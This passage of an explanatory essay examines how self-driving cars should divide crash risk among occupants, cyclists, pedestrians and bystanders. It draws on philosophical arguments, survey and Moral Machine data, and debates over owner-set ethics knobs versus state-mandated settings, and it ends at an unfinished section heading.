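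Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin have argued that such a user is merely unlucky, because he has done nothing that other users don't do. Kauppinen replies that bad luck may excuse Jerry from blame without making it fair for Janey to suffer for his trip. That is a good answer for an owner who goes out for lunch, but it is weaker for a child in the back seat, who did not choose the trip, or a patient with no other way to reach a hospital. It is also weaker for a robotaxi passenger. The company put the car on the road and maintains it but cannot be injured in a crash, so the passenger would bear a risk that the company largely created.

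Because Jerry's liability is low, Kauppinen suggests that the car might draw lots, with perhaps a 4/5 chance of endangering Jerry and a 1/5 chance of endangering Janey. If the car in the cyclist case took path B four times out of five, the occupant's risk before the draw would be 0.060 and the cyclist's 0.068. The higher of these is below the 0.07 on path B, so a lottery is better than either path by maximin. But this holds only before the draw, and the public might not accept a car that decided by chance whom to endanger.

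Kauppinen and the developers of the Munich planner both acknowledge a practical problem, that a car cannot tell a reckless person from one with a good excuse. People do this fairly well, so Kauppinen suggests two possible compromises. One is to accept some unjust harm in exchange for fewer crashes. The other is to require human drivers in places where cars often have to judge what people are doing, which would keep robotaxis out of busy city streets.

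A car could therefore apply the table's responsibility adjustment for the occupant more easily than the one for the cyclist. To discount the occupant's risk, it needs to know only that somebody is riding in it, although it would then miss exceptions such as the patient. It would have to judge the cyclist's conduct before discounting the cyclist's risk.

Looking for fault outside the car can also make other road users responsible for avoiding a danger that the car creates. Borenstein and colleagues criticise developers who tell pedestrians to behave more predictably, and proposals to make cyclists carry electronic devices that cars can detect. If cyclists had to carry such a device, a company might start to treat those without one as at fault.

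### Leaving bystanders out of it

Hübner and White argue that a car must not drive into uninvolved people, such as those on a pavement or in a roadside café, to save its occupants or other people on the road, even if doing so would result in fewer deaths. They would have the car minimise harm among those already involved in the crash. They give two accounts of who counts as uninvolved and do not choose between them.

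One account of who is uninvolved comes from Philippa Foot, who distinguished the right not to be harmed from the right to be helped and held that the first generally takes precedence. On this account, people are uninvolved when they would be safe if the car did nothing. The other account comes from Judith Jarvis Thomson, who imagined a runaway trolley heading for five workmen who had been warned of the danger and were paid extra for it. The mayor had invited a picnicker onto the only other track and given an assurance that it was safe. Thomson thought that the picnicker had a stronger claim to protection, at least if the mayor was deciding. On this account, people are uninvolved if they can reasonably expect to be safe where they are and have not accepted the dangers of traffic.

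The two accounts differ on someone driving in the next lane. That person would be safe if the car did nothing, so they are a protected bystander under the first account. They are not under the second, because they have chosen to enter traffic. In the cyclist case, both people are in danger on either path and both are in traffic, so neither is a bystander under either account, and the car should minimise harm by taking path A. If the cyclist were instead a pedestrian on the pavement, whom the car would hit only if it swerved, it would be wrong to swerve under both accounts.

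It is unclear what counts as an "action" under the first account. Contissa and colleagues argue that a human driver may be able to rely on the difference between steering into someone and failing to steer away, but a programmer cannot, because the programmer deliberately chooses in advance what the car will do in both cases. Hübner and White reply that the programmer is like a bystander at a railway switch, for whom doing nothing is a real option. The comparison is strained because the programmer helped put the car on the road, whereas the bystander did not set the trolley in motion.

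In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard illustrates the ordinary distinction between doing and allowing harm with the case of Bob, who will die of a snakebite unless he gets to hospital. A boulder blocks the road. Bob may not push it down a slope onto Victor, who is trapped below, because that would be doing harm. But if the boulder were already rolling towards Victor, Bob would not have to stop it with his car and miss his treatment, because driving on would only allow harm.

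With cars, however, staying on course can also do harm. In *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, Woollard adapts a case of Kamm's in which a self-driving car is taking a passenger to hospital down a narrow road and a pedestrian is trapped ahead. If the car stops, the passenger will die, and if it continues, it will kill the pedestrian. Woollard thinks the car must stop. But Foot's distinction, as Hübner and White apply it, would count the pedestrian as involved, because the pedestrian is not safe if the car carries on. With two dying passengers, their rule of minimising harm among the involved would seem to require the car to run over the pedestrian. Woollard's constraint gives the more plausible answer here, because it protects people from being run over whether or not the car has to turn to hit them.

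Woollard leaves open exactly how the constraint applies to a driverless car. When a person drives, others treat the car as an extension of the driver, so any harm the car does counts as harm the driver does. No one has quite that relation to a driverless car, and society may have to agree on who counts as acting through it. The constraint still applies, because people in the road need protection whoever is responsible.

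In a Tanner Lecture, Kamm raises a difficulty for any rule that protects bystanders absolutely. Kamm asks whether one may turn a trolley off its track and down a slope towards someone who is nowhere near a track, or divert a missile from a large city towards a small country town. Many people would divert the missile, although the townspeople are as uninvolved as customers in a café. Lawlor (2022) raises a similar puzzle in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, asking how a car could be forbidden to swerve if it is right to divert the trolley.

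One possible explanation is that the missile case is a single emergency, whereas a car's software sets a standing rule. If cars were allowed to mount the pavement whenever that would harm fewer people, pedestrians could no longer rely on cars staying off it, as they do every day. Hübner and White add that other drivers can anticipate a car more easily if it never enters certain areas. These reasons support a very strong presumption against swerving into bystanders, but not an exceptionless ban. They do not clearly rule out clipping one person on a pavement when a car has no other way to avoid hitting a crowded bus stop.

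Such a limit is best suited to emergencies. In normal driving, how close a car should travel to the kerb still depends on how the risk to people on the pavement is weighed against the risk to the occupants.

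## What do people want such cars to do?

Most people say that a self-driving car should kill its passenger if that would save ten pedestrians, but fewer want to buy such a car. Bonnefon and colleagues found this gap in six online surveys of 1,928 Americans, run between June and November 2015 and published in *Science* the next year. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them 25 cents each. In the basic scenario, which *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reproduces, ten pedestrians suddenly appear ahead of a car travelling at the speed limit. The car can either hit them or swerve into a barrier and kill its only passenger.

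| Survey | People | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice the passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 2 | 451 | Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save between 1 and 100 pedestrians? | 23% approved for one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number |
| 3 | 259 | How likely are you to buy each car, if a family member is riding with you? | Median of 19 out of 100 for a car that minimises deaths, 50 for one that protects its passengers |
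| 4 | 267 | How many of 100 points do you give a car that kills its passenger to save ten people? | Median of 50 for morality, 50 as a car for others, 33 as a car to buy |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law enforce such a sacrifice? | Average below 50 out of 100 in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | How likely are you to buy a car with and without such a law? | Median of 21 out of 100 with the law, 59 without |

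Participants morally approved of the sacrifice somewhat less when they imagined a family member in the car, but the average rating stayed above the midpoint, at between 54 and 66 out of 100. They still tended to think the sacrifice was right, but they did not want to own a car that would make it.

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. People tend to agree that everyone would be better off if all cars minimised deaths, but each person has a reason to ride in one that does not. Governments often solve such problems by making everyone follow the same rule, but participants disliked that idea. Bonnefon and colleagues also warn that such a law could cause more deaths than it prevented if it put people off buying safer cars.

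The buying figures are weaker evidence than the moral ones. Nobody could buy a driverless car in 2015, and even the protective car got a median of only 50. The drop from 59 to 21 may not mean that people resent government interference, because anyone who wants a protective car has a reason to avoid the regulated one, whoever wrote the rule. Most people who use a driverless car today hire it for a single trip, and none of these surveys asked whether people would refuse a ride.

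### Forty million decisions

Surveys like these can vary only a few features of a crash at a time. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, wanted to vary nine, which takes far more answers than an ordinary survey can collect. In June 2016, they put a game online that shows players two possible outcomes of a crash and asks which they prefer. The game went viral and collected about 40 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

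Each session has 13 dilemmas. One is random, and the other twelve cover six contrasts, with two dilemmas for each: humans and pets, more and fewer lives, young and old, men and women, fit and unfit, and high and low social status. The program also randomly varies which group the car will spare if it stays on course, whether one of the groups is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. This variation lets the researchers estimate how much each feature matters on average across scenes.

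The strength of a preference is the probability that players spare characters with a feature minus the probability that they spare characters without it. For youth, the difference is 0.49. Exactly one of the two groups survives each time, so players spared the young group about 75% of the time and the old group about 25%. The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

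Players had only a weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers. Awad and colleagues thought it too weak to matter much in policy debates. This result is compatible with the 2015 surveys, because players saw the crash from outside and were never asked to imagine themselves or their relatives in the car. The result suggests that people with no stake in the outcome see little moral difference between a passenger's life and a pedestrian's.

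Awad and colleagues also compared the 130 countries with at least 100 players each, which fell into three groups. The Western group includes North America and much of Europe. The Eastern group includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern group consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French ties. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern group and stronger in the Southern one. Southern players also strongly preferred to spare women and fit people, and they favoured humans over pets less than the other groups did. Players in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally. The preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers was about equally weak in all three groups.

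The players chose themselves, which is an obvious problem with the sample. Awad and colleagues accept that the players probably resemble the internet-connected people who are interested in such cars, and that policymakers should not treat the results as the final word. They defend the study by pointing out that the answers follow known cultural differences. For example, the more a country's culture resembles that of the United States, the more its players answered like Americans (a correlation of 0.49). This is good evidence that people did not click at random, but it does not show that the players were typical of their countries, because young, well-connected people in two countries could differ in the same way as the two populations as a whole.

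### When people may refuse to choose

The Moral Machine doesn't let players answer that the car should ignore whether someone is a man or a woman. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested how much this matters with 2,352 people from the United States and Britain, recruited to roughly match each country's population. Half had to choose which group the car should kill. Their answers were much like those of Moral Machine players, and 87.7% chose to save women over men. The other half could also choose to treat both groups equally, and 97.9% did so for men and women.

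Awad and colleagues replied in *Nature* that the wording had helped produce this result. The first two options referred to killing, whereas the third referred only to treating lives equally. An equally accurate description of the third option would be killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had anticipated the objection and run a second study, with 843 Americans, in which the third option was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). But as Awad and colleagues noted, support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

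Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from sliders that players could set after a session, one for each of the nine preferences. The midpoint meant treating both sides equally. Among 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, most still favoured the young, the law-abiding and the larger group. These people had spared high-status characters more often in the game, but they most commonly set the social status slider to equal treatment. The sliders started near the position that each player's choices implied, which may have pulled some answers towards those choices.

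The two teams disagree about age, but the most common answer both in Bigman and Gray's first study and on the sliders was to treat passengers and pedestrians equally. In the first study, equal treatment was also the most common answer to every other question except whether to save more people or fewer.

"Equal treatment" still does not determine what a car should do. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) argues that people want impartiality, meaning that victims' personal features should not influence the decision. An impartial car could stay on course, pick a victim at random or alternate between the two kinds of victim. The study offered 102 people these rules as the third option in dilemmas about gender, age and status. Participants chose the impartial option 76% of the time when it meant staying on course,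 67% when it meant a random choice and 61% when it meant alternating. Staying on course is not always sensible, though, because it would kill both a mother and her child in a case where swerving could save either one.

In the same study, only 41% of answers favoured ignoring age, compared with 77% and 61% in Bigman and Gray's two studies. The samples differed as well as the wording, and this one was small. Still, a regulator asking whether the public would let a car favour children could get either answer by choosing how to word the question.

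People's choices between one passenger and one pedestrian depend just as much on how researchers ask the question. In Bonnefon and colleagues' second survey, only 23% approved of sacrificing a passenger to save one pedestrian. But in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, which covers two studies of one-against-one dilemmas, only about a quarter of participants chose to sacrifice the pedestrian. The second of these studies, with 848 people, reversed what would happen if the car stayed on course, and the share hardly changed. One set of answers seems to favour the passenger and the other the pedestrian, and an engineer can't determine from either how much weight the public wants a car to give its passenger.

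### Where to drive between two cars

One objection to these dilemmas is that somebody is certain to die in all of them. Azim Shariff, who worked on both the 2015 surveys and the Moral Machine, responded in Inside Science that small shifts of risk in ordinary driving add up to similar trade-offs. Krügel and Uhl reply that in ordinary traffic, a car can often make a collision less severe only by making some collision more likely, and people may judge that trade-off differently from a choice between two certain deaths.

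They tested this with 29 traffic situations. Each participant saw one picture of a self-driving car between two other road users and could move it to any of 99 positions across the road. The chance of a collision was very small but rose steeply on whichever side the car moved towards, so the total chance was lowest in the middle. Because any collision would kill everyone involved, the middle was also the safest position for anyone inside the self-driving car.

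When one neighbouring car held more people than the other, the 1,807 German participants on average moved the self-driving car away from the fuller one instead of choosing the middle. This put the people in the emptier car at greater risk. Participants did much the same whether the self-driving car was empty or they imagined themselves inside it. A follow-up with 108 of them confirmed that nearly all understood where their own risk was lowest.

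Suppose a car is travelling between two others, with five people in the car on the left and one in the car on the right, and its chance of hitting each falls exponentially with distance. The position with the fewest expected deaths raises the passenger's own risk by about 15% and cuts expected deaths by about 13%, compared with staying in the middle. A passenger who accepts a 15% increase in a tiny risk gives up far less than one who agrees to die, so participants in the two studies could hold the same values and still answer differently. Krügel and Uhl similarly point out that people are more willing to enter a burning building to save a child if they think they might survive.

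Participants gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one person in it, although the difference was not quite statistically significant. The cyclist's greater vulnerability does not explain the difference, because in this study a collision was always fatal for everyone. Krügel and Uhl suggest that cyclists might deserve the extra room because they put others at less risk, which is also Berkey's reason for protecting cyclists.

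The results are less certain than "representative survey" suggests. Krügel and Uhl recruited 4,104 people and dropped the 56% who failed at least one of two comprehension questions. This may have made the public look more concerned with numbers than it is, because in the preprint, people who solved a well-known arithmetic puzzle gave more weight to the number of passengers when the self-driving car was empty. The study was also too imprecise to show that people treat their own risk exactly as they treat a stranger's. It compared different groups of people, and those who imagined themselves in the car adjusted its position by about a quarter less, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

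### Behind a virtual wheel

People may not drive as they say they would. Virtual reality lets researchers watch what people do in a simulated scene, and *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers on this research. Virtual reality and surveys can give very different results. In one study of the footbridge dilemma, with 40 people, 70% in virtual reality pushed a man off the bridge to save others, but only 20% endorsed doing so in a survey.

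The study method seems to matter less for driving. In *How does the method change what we measure?*, Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) compared virtual reality with text-based surveys and found very similar moral decisions. In most of the simulations that Pucci and Gagliardi describe, drivers tried to limit total harm and spared younger people over older ones.

Many drivers also chose to sacrifice themselves. Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, reported a "surprisingly high willingness" to do so, and Pucci and Gagliardi found that 70% were willing when five to seven pedestrians were in danger. Participants were also willing to swerve onto a pavement if this saved more lives, which Hübner and White's rule about uninvolved people would forbid. But in a study with only 15 people, nobody chose self-sacrifice. Virtual reality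 is particularly weak evidence on this question because participants who sacrifice themselves face no real danger.

It is better at showing what people do when they have no time to think. In one experiment, 32 drivers had two seconds to react in poor visibility. When they could avoid five pedestrians by hitting one, 43% did so. When the other path was empty, only 62.5% took it. The rest presumably failed to react properly rather than preferring to hit five people, which is a good reason not to use human behaviour in emergencies as a model for software. *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues, 2017) had 105 people choose between obstacles, and Pucci and Gagliardi note that their decisions became less consistent under time pressure.

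In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021), participants programmed their own cars to save either the driver or five pedestrians. Most saved the pedestrians, though fewer did when the driver faced a higher risk of injury. According to Pucci and Gagliardi, participants were also more willing to save the pedestrians when others had done the same. If so, knowing that everyone else's car would behave the same way might lead some of the people who rejected a self-sacrificing car in 2015 to accept one.

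### Opinion in cities with robotaxis

Few Americans have ridden in a self-driving car. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports that figure from a February 2026 survey. Batur and Pendyala (2026) surveyed 8,567 adults at about the same time and found that about 7% had. Even in Los Angeles County, where Waymo's cars are common, only about 5% of residents had taken one in the past year, according to LAist's *Waymos are everywhere in much of LA*.

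Americans are wary of self-driving cars. In an October 2025 Gallup poll, which UPI reported in April 2026, 19% said they would own or lease one, and 13% saw them as the safest option, down from 18% in 2018. In a 2025 Marist Poll of 1,542 adults, 56% said they were unlikely to try a self-driving taxi. In big cities, though, 31% were very likely to, compared with 3% to 14% elsewhere.

San Francisco has had robotaxis for years, and opinion there has moved the other way. *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025), by the advocacy group GrowSF, reported that support had risen from 44% in 2023 to 67%, and that supporters' main reason was the cars' safe driving. A newspaper poll of 1,077 registered voters, reported in Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*, found that 42% considered self-driving cars a good thing, 18% reacted negatively and 39% had mixed feelings.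 The polls asked different questions, but part of the gap may arise because people often choose a middle answer when they can, as in Bigman and Gray's study.

Familiarity with autonomous vehicles does not convince everyone that they are safe. In a poll for a safety campaign group, 36% of people in Austin considered them safe, as did 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston, according to FOX 4's *Poll*. At least 80% in each city wanted companies to report every collision to the government. Parents are especially cautious. InsideEVs' *How America Feels About Robotaxis* reported that about 30% of parents in Waymo's service areas would let their children ride in a robotaxi, compared with 12% in cities without Waymo. Parents in those areas may differ in other ways, so living near robotaxis may not explain the difference.

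These figures measure trust in the cars, not opinions about how the cars should divide risk. Someone may feel safe in a robotaxi because it drives carefully around everyone, or because they assume it would put their safety first.

### What the answers can justify

The answers describe people's opinions most reliably where different methods give the same result. People want cars to save more lives rather than fewer, and to ignore gender and social status. Their views on whether cars should favour the young depend heavily on the question asked. Outsiders have no strong preference between protecting passengers and protecting pedestrians, while people who imagine themselves in the car want more protection when death is certain than when the risk is small.

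Even mistaken public opinion might also limit what a company or government can do. Awad and colleagues argue that ethicists' work would be useless if citizens disagreed with the result and refused to use the cars. Suppose that human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some country, that protective self-driving cars would kill 200, and that cars which minimised deaths would kill 190. If requiring the cars that minimised deaths delayed the switch from human drivers by one year, 800 more people would die that year. Those cars would then save 10 more lives a year than the protective ones, so it would take 80 years to make up for the delay.

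But this argument depends on how people behave, and there is little evidence about that. Waymo's passengers evidently get in without knowing how the car weighs their safety against a pedestrian's. Public opinion may therefore be a weaker constraint than the buying figures from 2015 suggest, though it could suddenly become stronger after a crash. Awad and colleagues expect a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices children in a dilemma.

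The answers are much harder to treat as a moral standard. Paulo and colleagues list several philosophers, including Nyholm and John Harris, who question whether laypeople's preferences should inform policy on these decisions at all. Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white victims. The totals might well have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that cars should follow it. Awad and colleagues largely agree. They say public preferences need not be the main factor that decides policy, and that their own data on social status show the value of letting people reject their biases.

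A better argument for listening to the public is that people who bear a risk should have a say in it. Krügel and Uhl suggest that imposing a risk may be acceptable if there is a consensus for it, and that software trained on a representative sample's judgements could help to build one. But an average of those judgements would not show that everyone affected agrees. If one respondent in ten cycles regularly, the other nine could outvote the cyclists on how much room a car should leave them, even in a representative sample. To claim that cyclists agree, researchers would have to report the cyclists' answers separately and show that they too accept the result.

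## Should owners, manufacturers or the state set the trade-off?

Surveys can show how much weight people think a car should give its occupants' safety, but somebody still has to choose the weight. Owners could each choose a personal ethics setting, manufacturers could choose a setting for every car they sell, or the state could impose a mandatory ethics setting on all cars. At least one philosopher would prefer cars to have no ethics setting.

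### The owner's conscience

The philosopher Jason Millar used a thought experiment called the tunnel problem, which appeared in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), to argue that owners should decide. A self-driving car is approaching a narrow tunnel on a single-lane mountain road when a child trips and falls in front of the entrance. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill the person inside. Millar thinks neither choice is right for everybody. A very old driver might always sacrifice herself to save a child, and an animal lover might choose the wall even to spare a deer.

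In *You Should Have a Say in Your Robot Car's Code of Ethics*, Millar (2014) argues that this trade-off is an end-of-life decision for the person in the car, and that in medicine such decisions belong to the patient. A patient with cancer decides whether to have chemotherapy, and a dying patient decides whether doctors should try to restart their heart. On this view, engineers who pick one outcome for every driver are being paternalistic through design, just as doctors would be if they imposed their own answer. Millar suggests treating a failure to get the user's consent in such matters as a kind of product defect, so that the manufacturer would be liable for it as a doctor would be.

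In Millar's view, as Contissa and colleagues summarise it, a technology can act as a moral proxy, which means that it carries out a moral choice on somebody's behalf. This differs from the common view, described at the start of Millar's *Technology as Moral Proxy* (2015), that machines are morally neutral tools. If a car acts as a moral proxy, Millar thinks its owner should make the choice. But Millar would have designers ask owners only about matters serious enough to need their consent and, according to a blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, thinks there should be limits on what owners can choose.

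The comparison with medicine does not hold for the child. A patient who refuses chemotherapy risks only their own life, whereas an owner who tells the car never to hit the wall risks the child's. TDWI's *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent* (2023) points out that the buyer of a self-driving car signs consent forms, but nobody asks bystanders to sign one. Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, explains when it is reasonable to presume consent. Someone who orders a pizza uses the delivery driver as a means of getting it, the driver uses the customer as a means of earning a wage, and both would agree to this. But the customer cannot presume that the driver would also agree to be run over to stop the customer's car from crashing into a truck.

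The paternalism objection has a similar weakness. Thoma (2022) observes in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if the choice was theirs to make. Shifting danger onto children is not the owner's choice to make, so a law against it protects the children and is not paternalistic towards owners.

Millar's argument applies much better to the old driver who would rather die than kill a child, because she is giving up her own safety, as a patient may. It therefore supports letting owners make their cars more protective of other people, at least when they travel alone, but gives little support to letting them make their cars less protective.

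### The ethical knob

Contissa and colleagues describe a control that would turn both ways. Their "ethical knob" has three modes:

- In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save third parties.
- In impartial mode, everyone's life counts equally, so the car minimises deaths. If one person will die either way, it needs a default or a random choice.
- In egoistic mode, the car always sacrifices third parties to save its passengers.

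A buyer could get much the same result by choosing among cars that manufacturers had preset to different modes. But a knob also lets the passenger adjust the setting as circumstances change. Contissa and colleagues mention such circumstances as having a child on board, the number of passengers, and their age and life expectancy.

Three modes are enough only if the car knows who will die on each path. For uncertain cases, Contissa and colleagues propose a continuous knob that sets how much weight the passenger's life gets, with the rest going to third parties. The car multiplies each person's weight by their chance of dying and takes the path with the lower result.

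In their example, swerving has a 0.5 chance of killing the passenger, and staying on course has a 0.9 chance of killing a third party. The passenger has set the knob to 0.6, which values their own life 1.5 times as much as the third party's. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and staying scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. The table adds two other settings.

| Passenger weight | Score for swerving | Score for staying | What the car does |
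|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 | Swerves |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.36 | Swerves |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.27 | Stays on course |

The car's choice changes at a weight of about 0.64. A parent who usually drives with the knob at 0.6 and turns it to 0.7 when a child gets in would make the car stay on course instead of swerving. A small change in the facts can have the same effect. If the third party's chance of dying were 0.7 instead of 0.9, staying would score 0.28, and the car would stay on course with the knob still at 0.6. An impartial car would swerve in both cases.

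Contissa and colleagues also multiply the original scores by the number of people at risk. With four passengers and two third parties, swerving scores 1.2 and staying on course scores 0.72, so the car now stays on course. This complicates the case of a child on board, because the formula already counts the child as another passenger. A parent who also raises the passenger weight gives that child more protection than a child on the pavement, whose parents can't adjust the car's knob.

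Few owners could predict what their car would do with the weight set to 0.6. It may help to think of the weight as an exchange rate between risk to the passenger and risk to others. At 0.6, the car will put up to 1.5 units of risk on a third party to spare its passenger one unit. At 0.75 the limit is 3 units, and at 0.95 it is 19.

### Who can plead necessity?

Contissa and colleagues think the knob would also have a legal advantage. They compare a human driver, a programmer and a knob user in the three standard collision choices, assuming the driver did nothing to create the danger. The table shows whether they think each could legally defend staying on course.

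| Case | Human driver | Programmer | Knob user |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Several pedestrians or one passer-by | Yes, because the driver lets people die instead of killing someone | Doubtful, because the programmer chose the deaths in advance | No. The car should minimise deaths at any setting |
| (b) One pedestrian or the passenger | Yes, by necessity | Only where the law extends necessity to people who are not in danger themselves | Perhaps, by necessity |
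| (c) Several pedestrians or the passenger | Yes, by necessity | No, in any country | Perhaps, by necessity |

Necessity is a defence for people who break the law to avoid a serious danger. A driver who stays on course in cases (b) and (c) is trying to survive, whereas a programmer is in no danger and chooses which strangers will die. A driver may therefore have a defence for staying on course in case (c), even though no programmer could lawfully make that choice on the driver's behalf. The knob is meant to solve this by returning the choice to the person whose life is at stake.

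Contissa and colleagues cite the philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio, who rejects utilitarian programming because, he argues, the law does not generally allow anyone to kill an innocent person to save others. English courts have been strict about this. In 1884, a court convicted Tom Dudley and Edwin Stephens of murder for killing a sick cabin boy for food after a shipwreck. In 2000, judges allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins, knowing that the weaker twin would die. But the weaker twin was living off the stronger one's body, both would otherwise have died within months, and the surgeons had the court's permission beforehand. A pedestrian who would be safe if the car swerved is in a very different position from the weaker twin. The sailors' conviction also casts some doubt on the human driver's defence, at least in England, because they too were in mortal danger.

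The knob user's defence is even weaker. Lawyers distinguish a justification, which makes an act lawful, from an excuse, which leaves the act wrong but clears the person of blame, for instance because fear overwhelmed them. If necessity justifies saving the passenger, other people may lawfully help, so a programmer could set the car to do it and the knob would be unnecessary. If necessity only excuses people who act under extreme pressure, an owner who calmly sets the knob at home has no better claim to that excuse than a programmer has. The knob makes a legal difference only if the law excuses people for saving themselves even when they planned it in advance.

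Contissa and colleagues base the defence on the danger to the passenger's own life, which the passenger foresaw when setting the knob. But by their own account, the defence requires a present danger, and there is none when the owner sets the knob. Even if the defence succeeded, it would rule out only criminal punishment, so the owner might still have to pay compensation.

### Who answers for a selfish setting?

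The philosopher Patrick Lin argues in *Here’s a Terrible Idea* (2014) that choosing in advance makes the owner more blameworthy. We can excuse a driver who swerves by reflex because the driver had hardly any time to choose, but an owner who picks a selfish setting knows and intends that the car will hit other people first if it must hit someone. Lin likens this difference to the one between manslaughter and murder. That seems too harsh, since every motorist knows that driving might kill someone, and we don't call them murderers when it does. But planning does make the owner more responsible for the result.

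Letting owners choose the ethics setting would not free the manufacturer from blame either. In a survey that Lin cites, 44% of people wanted a personal ethics setting and only 12% wanted the manufacturer to decide, so companies might be tempted to offer one and leave the responsibility to customers. Lin imagines settings that let a car spare rich people over poor people, or Christians over Muslims. A victim could sue the company both for writing software that made her a target and for letting the owner switch it on. Lin doubts that a setting valuing the owner's life above everyone else's is very different, because self-love can amount to indifference towards others.

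Contissa and colleagues agree that a manufacturer would be liable if its knob allowed an illegal choice, and they leave each legal system to decide how much selfishness to permit. Suppose an owner values their own life 99 times as much as a stranger's, which gives weights of 0.99 and 0.01. Swerving has a 2% chance of killing the owner, and staying on course will certainly kill the stranger. The weighted expected harm is 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198 for swerving and 0.01 for staying, so the car stays on course and kills the stranger, although swerving had a 98% chance of killing nobody. If the owner's weight were capped at 0.6, the weighted harm would be 0.012 for swerving and 0.4 for staying, and the car would swerve.

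A cap prevents the worst results, but somebody has to choose its level. A cap of 0.6 would mean that society lets owners value themselves one and a half times as much as others, which needs much the same defence as a mandatory setting would.

Contissa and colleagues also expect insurers to charge more for selfish settings, because these make the car more likely to injure third parties. If a selfish setting causes two extra deaths per billion kilometres, a car travels 15,000 km a year, and each death costs the insurer $5 million, the extra premium would be about $150 a year. Many owners would probably pay that to protect their families. The money might help a victim's relatives, but it would not make the road safer. Higher premiums would also let richer people buy protection by putting others at greater risk, which was Berkey's worry about selling self-driving cars that favour their occupants.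 Insurance pricing could supplement a cap but would be a poor replacement for one.

### Why everyone might prefer a rule

Gogoll and Müller argue in *Autonomous cars* that personal settings would leave nearly everybody worse off. They accept that such settings respect people's differing moral views, but they think owners would face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, yet everyone does worse than if they had all cooperated.

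In Gogoll and Müller's model, three people travel in two cars, and each is equally likely to be in any seat. If both cars minimise deaths, a crash that must kill the occupants of one car kills the person travelling alone, so each person has a 1/3 chance of dying. If each car protects its own occupants instead, the crash is equally likely to kill the pair or the person alone. This raises the average number of deaths from 1 to 1.5 and each person's chance of dying to 1/2.

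The dilemma is easier to see with larger numbers. Suppose a car in a collision must always kill either its one passenger or five pedestrians. An impartial car kills the passenger, and a selfish one kills the pedestrians. On average, each person will be the passenger once for every five times they are one of the pedestrians. Each time that person would be killed counts as one unit of risk.

| | Everyone else's car is impartial | Everyone else's car is selfish |
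|---|---|---|
| Your car is impartial | 1 | 6 |
| Your car is selfish | 0 | 5 |

Making your own car selfish always spares you one unit, because it saves you on the one occasion when you are the passenger. But if everybody does this, each person ends up with five units instead of one. Bracanović adds that even owners who started with a moral setting would switch once they realised selfish owners were taking advantage of them. A promise to be impartial would not help, since each owner could gain by secretly breaking it. Gogoll and Müller therefore want the state to impose an industry standard on manufacturers, with the maxim "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

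The model assumes that owners would choose selfishly. Surveys of buyers partly support this, but Krügel and Uhl suggest that the dilemma may lessen when people face a small risk instead of certain death. If only one owner in ten were selfish, the average risk in the example would be 1.4 units, much closer to 1 than to 5. Other people would still bear all the extra risk, so a regulator would have a reason to act even if selfish owners were rare.

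The assumption of equal exposure is more doubtful. In the example, which setting is safer for a person depends on whether they are more often the passenger or a pedestrian. Someone who is the passenger six times and never a pedestrian faces six units of risk if all cars are impartial and none if all are selfish. The reverse is true for someone who is always a pedestrian. With five pedestrians for every passenger, most people would still gain from a mandatory impartial setting.

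In ordinary driving, more people might lose from an impartial rule. When a car travels between a truck and a cyclist, as in the earlier example, equal weights give the occupant and the cyclist the same risk. Giving the occupant triple weight cuts the occupant's risk by 42% and raises the cyclist's by 73%. Someone who was the occupant in more than about 63% of such encounters, and the cyclist in the rest, would therefore be safer if every car favoured its occupants this much. This probably describes many people who drive everywhere and seldom cycle. They have no self-interested reason to accept an impartial rule, so the case for imposing it on them has to rest on fairness to cyclists.

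Gogoll and Müller's model covers collisions between two cars. Equal exposure is a better assumption there, because anyone who regularly travels by car is about as likely to be in one car as in the other.

The prisoner's dilemma is also an argument against selfish settings, not all differences between owners. If the state forbade a passenger weight above 0.5, no owner could set the car to favour themselves, and Millar's old driver could still choose to protect the child. This limit would keep most of the benefit of a mandatory setting. An owner who chose a very low weight might raise the total risk slightly, but would bear the increase themselves if nobody else was in the car.

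### Doing without a setting

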